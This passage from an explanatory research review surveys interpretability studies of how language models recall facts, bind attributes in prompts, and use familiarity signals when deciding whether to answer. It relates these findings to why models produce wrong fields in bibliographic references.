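Newer models show the same broad division between early work on the subject and later work at the last token. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both stages in every text-only language model it tested, but only the later stage in LLaVA-type vision-language models, which add image input to an existing language model. This suggests that a model has to identify the subject early enough for the early layers to enrich it. A vague description of a paper might cause a similar problem if the model identifies the paper only in later layers, though the study did not test this.

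The details vary between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers matter more for recall in Qwen-based models than in GPT models. The paper also found that when the subject is a single token, more of the recall happens at the next word. It attributes this to one token giving the model too little room to accumulate information about the subject.

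Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, revised the account of enrichment more substantially. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models completed correctly. They then copied the subject's hidden state from one layer into all later layers, which stops any further processing of the subject. On average, the models still gave the right answer when this processing stopped after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

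To find out which layers a model needed before that point, Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject's hidden states in other layers with those from a prompt about a different person, such as Bill Gates. The model usually needed several layers, but it could skip some in between in 33.1% of cases for Llama and 78.6% for Qwen. So the model did not look up the fact at a single layer.

In 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen, the researchers also found a backup route, a different set of layers that could produce the same answer. These routes were longer and finished later, on average around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models use them in normal operation.

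The subject's final, enriched hidden state was often not enough for the model to answer correctly. When Hochman and colleagues kept that state but replaced the earlier ones, Llama failed to answer correctly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. The last token apparently draws on the subject at several stages of processing, including before enrichment is complete.

Most of this evidence comes from questions the models answered correctly, so it can't show whether a weakly learned page range has any backup routes. Some of the correct answers may not involve recall. Studies often pool exact recall with guesses and simple rules of thumb, but *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates them. A model using a rule of thumb could get a person's nationality right because the name sounds Japanese.

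### How one field can fail alone

Enrichment can supply one attribute and leave out another. Allen-Zhu and Li found a very similar pattern in one version of their invented biographies, where probes could recover a person's date of birth from the name alone but hardly ever the employer. The hidden state for a title might likewise contain the first author and venue but not the page range.

Different relations may also depend on different layers. Hochman and colleagues found that each relation used its own set of layers, although the relations that needed the most layers sometimes differed between the two models. A model could therefore process the subject fully enough to recall one field but not another.

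Relation transfer probably fails less often, since the wrong values in near misses are nearly always of the right type. If the model lost the information about which field to write, it might give a city where the venue should be. Errors between fields of the same type would be hard to notice, such as giving the year of a preprint instead of the year of the journal article.

Extraction depends on heads that handle particular kinds of attribute. In Pythia-2.8B, one subject head extracted basketball but no other sport, while another extracted several kinds of facts about countries. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the specificity of a relation, judged by its range of possible answers, predicted how concentrated its features were in individual heads. Years and page ranges differ greatly in their range of possible answers, so a model may extract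 them in different ways even if the title's hidden state contains both.

Most of these studies looked only at the first token of the answer or at answers one token long, so they largely avoid a problem that author lists pose. After writing "Fedus", a model must write "Zoph" next, although "Fedus", "Zoph" and "Shazeer" are all authors of the paper. The model has to extract the same kind of attribute several times, in the right order and without repeats. This may be one reason that models recall first authors better than co-authors.

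The three steps also require the subject to be in the text already. It is there when Zhong and colleagues give a model a title and ask for the authors, but not if GPT-4.1 wrote the authors before the title, as in Niimi's template.

### Binding IDs in the prompt

A model given several subjects also has to keep each attribute attached to the right one, which researchers call binding. For example, a model with search may read ten references before it writes one. The information is then in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall it from its weights.

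Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with prompts about two people, such as one that puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked where each person lives. They found that the model marks each pair with what they call a binding ID. An ID consists of two vectors, and the model adds one to the hidden state of the person and the other to that of the country. Alice and France share one ID, and Bob and Thailand share another. For an attribute *a* in pair *k*, the hidden state is approximately

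hidden state = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

where *f*(*a*) represents the attribute and *b*(*k*) is the vector that the pair's binding ID adds to the attribute. To find Bob's city, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 prompts. They could then swap the IDs in LLaMA-30B without changing the text or the rest of the hidden states. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the original text.

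| IDs swapped | First person's city | Second person's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Between the countries | 0 | 3 |
| Between the people | 0 | 1 |
| Between both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of IDs reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the IDs to produce its answers.

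The IDs are not perfectly distinct. When Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs very similar IDs, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. They also tested whether IDs from other tasks would work in the capitals task. With three pairs, IDs from a fruit task gave 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own IDs and 33% for guessing. IDs from a biography task gave only 47%. Unlike the other tasks, the biography task had attributes several tokens long, as many fields of a reference are.

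Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that part of this signal represents order. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects and the boxes that held them. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers, the hidden states of the boxes lay along a direction that corresponded to their place in the list. When Dai and colleagues moved Box Z's hidden state one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone, and when they moved it two steps, the model answered "map". Some steps repeated an item or skipped one.

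This order differs from a token's exact position in the text. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information of the people and countries and found little effect on the answers. A model can therefore treat Box M as the second box even when extra words move it later in the text.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied what makes binding IDs develop. They trained small models from scratch on sequences with the same pattern as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The training sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so the models could not succeed by memorizing pairs. They then swapped the binding IDs and counted how often the answer changed to the other attribute.

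The answer flipped in every case when the training data was varied, in 23% of cases when the vocabulary had only five tokens, and in 44% when each token had appeared in training only as a subject or only as an attribute. The 44% rate may be partly due to the test being harder, since it reversed those roles. A simple network without attention also reached 100% with varied data, so the variety of the training text seems to matter more than the transformer design.

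### When a prompt contains many pairs

Order works less well as a guide in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie". They found that models combine three signals to answer a question about one group:

- A positional signal gives the group's place in the list.
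- A lexical signal uses the word in the question, so "Ann" leads to whatever Ann loves.
- A reflexive signal points directly to the answer's own token.

The reflexive signal is useful because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Pete loves pie", the hidden state of "Pete" can't contain "pie", so the model needs a way to get from "pie" back to "Pete" to answer "Who loves pie?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the last token's hidden state from one prompt and inserted it into another, so that each signal pointed to a different group. The positional signal determined the answer at the start and end of a 20-group list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the answers that matched none of the signals came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated. For Gemma 2 2B, a formula with all three signals reproduced the model's probabilities with a similarity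 of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with only the positional signal scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely.

Long gaps between the groups made this worse. With 10,000 tokens of filler text, Gemma had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

This could explain why the wrong page range in Rao and Callison-Burch's test ended just before the right one began. If Gemini's search returned the volume's table of contents, the model could have taken the range from the neighboring entry.

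Models also have trouble when one token has to carry information about more than one subject. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes separate "slots" for the current subject and the previous one. A model can usually avoid this trouble by attending to the token where each subject was the current one, but it does worse on prompts that require a single token to store several bindings.

A model sometimes answers wrongly even though it still holds the binding. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion weights. Each model was given eight pairs, each a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. The two best-performing models made too few errors to analyze. For the other 14, a probe trained on the hidden states could identify the right action word in a median of 29% of the wrong answers, compared with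 12.5% for picking one of the eight words at random. Corrected for guessing, the probe's rate is about 19%, so most of the errors left no binding that the probe could read.

Ravulapalli and colleagues checked that the probe was not just picking up words from the prompt. When they changed only the noun in the question and left the list alone, the probe's answer usually changed with the noun in most of the models. They then used steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs to see how its output changes. They moved the hidden state away from the model's answer and toward the probe's, without using the correct answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points. It also turned some right answers into wrong ones, because the probe is sometimes wrong.

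### Whether stored facts have a similar tag

Binding IDs apply to facts in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish these facts, which a model holds in its hidden states, from facts learned in training, which it recalls through its weights. The recall experiments above did not test whether a stored subject and its attributes share a tag, so it is uncertain whether they do.

A stored fact would need a different kind of tag from a fact in a prompt, where "Alice" and "France" are separate tokens that can carry the same ID. A paper's venue has no token of its own until the model writes it. During enrichment, the model loads the venue into the title's hidden state, and only this shared location connects the two. This works if the weights load only that paper's attributes. But if a similar title causes the weights to load "NeurIPS" as well, there may be nothing to mark it as another paper's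 venue. Extraction would then favor the venue with the stronger signal, and if that is "NeurIPS", the result would be a substituted field.

Binding IDs avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the words in a title. Two papers with almost identical titles still get different IDs if they appear at different places in a list. To recall a stored fact, though, the model has to use a key that it computes from the title, so similar titles tend to produce similar keys.

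Wang and Sun show how similar names could also interfere during training. Suppose that two subjects, *a* and *b*, activate a layer's internal units in patterns α and β. Both use the same output weights, so an update meant for one also changes the other. For a training step of size η, the change in *b*'s representation is

Δ*b* = −η‖β‖² × (gradient for *b*) − η(α · β) × (gradient for *a*)

The first term is the intended update. The second comes from learning about *a*, and it disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap. If both patterns have length 1 and an overlap of 0.3, learning about paper A moves paper B's representation 30% as far as paper A's, in the same direction. This calculation treats the patterns as fixed and covers only one layer.

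In Wang and Sun's experiments, transformers learned to reverse facts well when every subject had its own representation. Across different model and dataset sizes, they scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first. The researchers then gave the subjects two-part names, with several subjects sharing each first or last name. A model they designed to handle reversal did worse as more subjects shared names. These results support the idea that names interfere with each other, but they concern reversal and don't show that interference causes swapped attributes. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with invented cities also support the idea of interference, since only the cities with realistic names did much damage to what the model knew about real ones.

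Hochman and colleagues also looked for a hidden state that clearly identified the subject. They inserted the subject's hidden state into another prompt and checked whether the model could reproduce the subject's full name. Along the main recall route, this worked at some layer in only 12.9% of cases for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. The models may therefore recall an attribute without first clearly representing the subject's identity, although this method could miss a representation that takes a different form. Even a clear representation of the subject would not be a tag that the subject and attribute share.

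Li and Webb's results suggest one reason training might not produce such a tag. Their models developed binding IDs when the pairings changed in every sequence, so memorizing them was useless. In real training text, a paper has the same authors every time, so a model can predict their names by memorizing them and has little need for a more general way to keep papers apart.

A direct test would give a model the same invented papers once in the prompt and once through training, and compare how often it swaps their attributes. Some pairs of papers would have similar titles and others very different ones. If stored facts lack a tag that works like a binding ID, similar titles should increase swaps much more for papers learned in training than for papers in the prompt.

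Both kinds of error can occur in a single list of references, because each finished entry becomes part of the model's input for the next. If a wrong co-author also appears in the entry above, the model may have bound the name to the wrong paper, but a name that appears nowhere earlier in the text must have come from the model's weights.

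## Familiar names and the decision to answer

In the biomedical test, most models almost always gave a reference, but Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests. Research on model internals suggests that the decision to answer depends partly on whether the model recognizes the name in the question. A model can recognize a paper's title without storing the paper's page range, so a familiar title could lead it to answer questions it should decline.

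### Features for known and unknown names

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each hidden state consists of 2,304 numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into parts that are easier to interpret. It has a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds the hidden state *h* approximately as a weighted sum:

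*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *a*₁ is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant vector. Training pushes most activations to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is active.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They had Gemma 2 complete sentences about the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than the other.

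Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them distinguished known from unknown for all four kinds of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The clearest features were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right, so their study can't show how the features respond to these partly known entities, which matter most for near misses. The remaining groups, known and unknown, are also less distinct than their names suggest. A film with two right attributes counts as known however many others the model gets wrong. A paper would count as unknown if the model got its authors, year and venue wrong, even if it could write the title perfectly.

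To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the chat model's hidden states. They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The autoencoders came from the version of Gemma without chat training, so chat training probably used a signal that already existed.

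The features also seem to affect recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more to the names of known entities, and steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known. A weak familiarity signal could therefore make a model both less able to recall a fact and more likely to decline to answer.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more interpretable copy of the model by replacing the units in its feed-forward networks with 30 million features, then mapped how those features influenced one another for a given prompt. To check the map, they changed some of those features in the original model.

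When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The two maps suggest these steps:

1. Any message from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, which lead the model to begin with an apology.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
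3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which lets the features that promote a particular sport determine the response.

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with a word such as "Underspecified".

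A similar process seems to explain a false reference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

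Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognized Karpathy's name but had not stored any of his papers. But Karpathy has written several widely cited papers, and the model may have stored one and recalled a more famous paper in its place. Either way, "known answer" features were active just before a wrong answer, so they seem to depend more on the name than on the requested fact.

If so, familiarity with one field can lead the model to answer a question about another. In the following example with invented numbers, support for declining starts at 5, and a familiar title lowers it by 4, whichever field the question is about. The model answers if its best candidate has more support than declining does.

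| Question | Support for declining | Support for best candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue of a familiar paper | 1 | 4 (the right venue) | Right answer |
| Pages of a familiar paper | 1 | 2 (a plausible range) | Wrong answer |
| Venue of an unfamiliar paper | 5 | 3 (a common venue) | No answer |

To decline only the page range, the model would need a signal that depends on whether it has stored that field, and it would need to act on that signal in the middle of a reference. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model begins its response, which happens well before it reaches the page range.

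They also warn that they have found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Names that a model recognizes but knows little about

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example of partial familiarity. For years, Li has asked new models about Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

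*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared familiarity with accuracy in four Polish models. Brzezinka asked the models who each person was, using the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure athletes and 42 invented ones. To measure familiarity, Brzezinka trained probes on the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model answered. The table gives the probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random famous name as more familiar than a random invented one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It also gives the number of famous athletes for whom all five of a model's answers were correct, under a strict and a lenient standard.

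| Model size (billions of weights) | AUROC of the probe | Athletes fully correct, strict | Athletes fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model had hidden states that separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet it rarely gave fully correct answers about the famous athletes. Small models mostly failed the strict standard by identifying the athlete correctly and then adding false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. (The strict standard also failed some answers only because the length limit had cut them off.)

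The familiarity signal almost never led these models to decline. Across 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, the models declined twice and hedged once.

Distinguishing Lewandowski from an invented athlete is an easy test, so Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used 1,200 real Polish people and cities at ten levels of popularity, plus 240 invented names. In seven models adapted to Polish, the familiarity score rose with popularity, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In five others, from the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families, the score still separated real names from invented ones, but its correlation with popularity was at most 0.11. Because the score in these five models hardly distinguishes famous names from obscure ones, it is unlikely to show how much information the models have about either.

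In the main test of four of these models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. It declined 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka therefore attributes the refusals partly to a general caution about biographies. The answers the model did give were still unreliable. It was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 entities it answered questions about.

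*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) measured separately whether newer commercial models recognized public figures and whether they got individual attributes right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized 92.7% of the public figures in the test. Among those, it got the age right for 97.1%, the occupation for 92.6% and the country of residence for 87.2%. Recognition alone doesn't determine how reliable each attribute will be.

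Models can also recognize a name mistakenly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mistook a slightly altered name for the real person's in 66% of cases. It claimed to know only about 5% of people with wholly invented names, compared with 14 to 20% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Matching an altered name to a real person helps when a user has misspelled the name. But someone checking a reference with a slightly wrong title could get a real paper's details and take them as confirmation that the reference is correct.

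### Whether models ordinarily use these features

Steering can push a feature far beyond its normal range. A change that large might cause refusals through parts of the network that normally aren't involved in refusing. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had steered in Gemma 2 2B.

They first confirmed the original findings. On 800 entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

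Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to specific values at the last token of the name and tested the model on 400 new questions. When they left the feature alone, its activation never exceeded 31.7, and the model declined to answer 37.0% of the questions. Setting the feature to about 15.5, a high but normal value, raised refusals to 38.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Setting it to about 118, the level the original steering had reached, raised them to 49.0%.

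Another test used entities with two names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name than with the rare one. When Che and Li copied the common name's whole hidden state into the rare-name question, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature left it almost unchanged, at 0.2 points lower. The hidden state at the name therefore affects accuracy, but it may do so by carrying the facts themselves as well as any sign of familiarity.

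For the remaining tests, they matched questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones and exchanged the features' normal values:

- Installation copies a value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's. If the value is enough to produce refusals, the model should start to decline.
- Removal copies a value the other way. If refusals depend on the unknown entity's value, they should become less common.
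- Rescue changes an earlier layer so that refusals fall, then restores the normal value. If refusals return, the earlier layer's effect passed through the feature.

They also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities, in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they tested 147 features that help a small model, Pythia-70M, match verbs to their subjects. The table gives the share of the normal difference in behavior that each exchange reproduced or removed, and the share of the earlier layer's effect that rescue reversed.

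| Tested signal | Installation (%) | Removal (%) | Rescue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12 | 7 | not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5 | 20 | not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 27 | 61 | 9 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 89 | 7 | 26 |
| Grammar features, Pythia | 95 | 95 | 88 |

Gemma declined 27.7 percentage points more often for unknown entities than for known ones, and installing the unknown-entity feature accounted for only about three of those points. None of the four single-feature results was clearly different from zero. The same tests can detect a strong effect, as they did for the grammar features.

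The broader directions had larger effects, but the two models differed. In Llama, installing the direction was almost enough to produce the refusals, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction had a substantial effect, but installing it did not reproduce most of the difference.

Che and Li conclude that even if a feature tracks familiarity and can steer refusals, the model may not use it. Their results don't rule out every role for these two features, because Che and Li edited one token at a time, and a model may spread the signal over several tokens and many features.

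Work on other models also shows that familiarity is easier to detect than to control. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar entity feature in Qwen3.6-27B, with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it did not improve the model's choice of when to decline. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced right answers from 8% to none.

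Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". The model's hidden states separated the two perfectly, and distinguished common real entities from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.993. But when the researchers steered the model with a direction that perfectly separated real from invented, it declined less often and made up more answers. A second such direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. It was at 83° to the direction that promotes refusals, close to the 90° expected of unrelated directions.

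Some familiarity directions do control refusals. Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B using the difference between its average hidden states for well-known and unfamiliar athletes. Steering in one direction raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero. This required changes of at most about 39% of the hidden state's length, compared with about 200% in Ferrando and colleagues' steering, but Brzezinka applied the change at every token. Brzezinka did not test whether the model normally uses this direction.

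### What remains of the account

Strong evidence from several model families and methods indicates that hidden states distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. It is much less certain that models turn this signal into a refusal through a few identifiable features. That doubt also applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues needed unusually large changes too. However, they changed whole groups of features, and Che and Li did not test that model. The explanation of the Karpathy case is therefore plausible, but it covers only one false reference, and nobody has yet shown how often models make errors this way.

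Other models may not decline by default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They compared the scores of the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin a refusal. Parts of the network that favor answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favor declining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

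These questions had no definite answer or lacked a document needed to answer them, so they don't test the effect of familiar names. But if the same pattern holds for references, a model might give a wrong page range because the signal to decline is too weak, even if a familiar title hasn't suppressed it.

The best evidence that a model's judgment of what it can answer is separate from its knowledge comes from training. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven open models whether they could answer a question correctly, and scored each response as

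judgment = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then trained the models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six the judgments became worse at predicting which questions the model would get right. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.739 to 0.519, little better than guessing. Direct training of the judgments improved them in every model. It changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points in all but the smallest model.

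After learning the new facts, some models more often judged that they couldn't answer questions they would have got right. Larger Qwen models tended instead to judge that they could answer questions they then got wrong. Adding papers to a model's training could therefore improve its references without making it better at declining to give the ones it still can't recall.

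## Detecting which part is wrong

Researchers have tried to detect errors from a model's hidden states and from how its answers vary when they repeat a question. Checking each field of a reference against a bibliographic database is more direct, as long as the search returns the right paper.

### Probes for each field

Chen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they judged the strongest of their nine models. They put labels around each field of the references the model had generated, ran the model on the labeled text, and collected the hidden state of every token. The venue probe, for example, used only the tokens of the venue and learned to separate right venues from wrong ones. They kept all references on the same topic together, in either the training set or the test set.

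Each probe detected errors in its own field with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the field. On any other field, its AUROC was only 0.46 to 0.59, close to guessing. Performance also varied by layer. The author probe did best in layer 46 of 64 (0.935), and the title probe did best in the last layer (0.888).

Many of the model's references are to papers that don't exist, so several fields are wrong at once. A probe that detected made-up papers in general should therefore work on every field. Because these probes failed to transfer between fields, they must rely on something more specific. This need not be a separate memory process for each field, since a pattern that separates right names from wrong ones may not separate right digits from wrong ones. The probes transferred noticeably better in Mistral-Small-24B, so the separation between fields also depends on the model.

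The probes read tokens that the model had already written, so they may detect implausible values instead of failed recall. This is most likely for the year probe, which did best in layer 2, at 0.830, and got worse in later layers. A hidden state that early mostly contains information about the token itself and its neighbors. A probe could do fairly well there just by learning that models get recent years wrong more often.

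The author probe could similarly learn which names tend to appear in correct references. Some of the 50 topics overlap, such as "Representation learning and self-supervised learning" and "Self-supervised learning for vision", so the same famous paper could appear in both the training and test sets. Chen and colleagues also asked about every topic in eight citation styles and three list lengths, so a well-known paper had many chances to appear. Keeping each paper in only one set would show how much this overlap affects the results.

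The probe can score high on the author field without being able to find the wrong name in a list. If one of six authors is wrong, the whole field counts as wrong, so the probe learns to treat the tokens of all six names as errors.

Zhong and colleagues trained a probe to separate right author names from wrong ones, using the hidden state at the end of each name a model wrote. Its AUROC was 0.814 in Qwen3-32B and 0.818 in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. But over 97% of the names were wrong, and the few right ones probably came mostly from famous papers, so the probe may have learned to recognize famous papers. Comparing right and wrong names within the same list would be a better test.

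### Neurons linked to errors

Chen and colleagues also looked for individual units, or neurons, in the feed-forward networks whose activity went with errors in a particular field. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

contribution = |activity| × length of the neuron's output vector / length of the layer's output vector

They then trained a classifier to predict errors from the contributions of all 1.77 million neurons. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that the classifier selected in more than 60% of the runs. After they dropped the neurons associated with correct answers, each field had between 30 (for the DOI) and 224 (for the title) left.

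To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers changed the neurons' activity while the model wrote new references. The table shows how often, in percent, each field was right when they changed that field's own neurons. The last column shows the results of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Field | No change | Activity × 4 | Switched off | Random neurons off |
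|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Switching off the neurons raised accuracy by about six percentage points each for titles and authors, or roughly six references, since each condition had only about 100. Accuracy hardly changed for DOIs, fell slightly for years, and fell six points for venues. The average gain across the five fields was one point. Halving the activity of the venue neurons instead left venue accuracy at 41.1%, so no change to those neurons improved it.

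The comparison with random neurons looks better, with an average difference of 8.6 points, but only because switching off random neurons did so much harm. The p-value was 0.062, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The test treated each field as one observation and dropped the venue as a tie, leaving four observations. With only four, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, however large the gains are, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

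Quadrupling the neurons' activity lowered accuracy in all five fields (p = 0.031). Chen and colleagues consider this their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors, but they did not amplify random neurons, which might also lower accuracy. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, so it seems to have disrupted the whole reference.

The neurons may not be specific to one field. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it to 46.5%.

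### A signal before the answer

Before a model writes anything, its hidden state contains some information about how reliable the answer will be. Zhong and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B the title and year of each of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. They then used a linear formula to predict the logarithm of each paper's citation count from the hidden state at the last token of the question. The predictions accounted for 61.5% of the variation (R²) for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral, compared with 13% for predictions from the title's text alone. After they removed what the title's text could predict, the hidden states still accounted for 52.0% and 48.3% of the remaining variation, so these states reflect more than how popular the subject is.

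Papers with higher predicted citation counts had fewer author errors, but the difference was small. Zhong and colleagues sorted the papers into ten groups by predicted citations. Qwen's mean error rate fell from 0.994 in the lowest group to 0.843 in the highest, and Mistral's fell from 0.995 to 0.879. Even for the papers these models seem to recall best, most author lists were largely wrong. Predicted citation counts might be more useful for a larger model that recalls more.

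They also estimated that this internal signal accounts for 67.3% of the link between citation count and errors in Qwen and 51.9% in Mistral. These figures don't show that the models use the signal, because it is an estimate of the citation count and would account for much of the link even if it had no effect on the answers.

Steering gives more direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues calculated the difference between each model's average hidden state for papers whose authors it got right and its average for those it got wrong. They then pushed the model's hidden states toward the "wrong" side on 50 papers that it normally did well on. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Pushes of the same size in random directions raised it to between 30 and 48% in Qwen and to about 50% in Mistral. Much of the damage in Qwen could therefore come from disturbing the model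 at all, but the remaining increase suggests that the direction also matters.

Steering along the direction that predicts citations had a similar effect, with error rates of 58% and 64%. Steering in the opposite direction did not help the models recall authors they had got wrong. This makes sense if the signal reflects how familiar a paper is, because making a paper seem more familiar can't supply a missing name.

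For the same reason, we shouldn't expect the signal to show which field is wrong. Zhong and colleagues asked only about authors, so we don't know whether the hidden state would differ for a question about pages.

### Errors that look like recall

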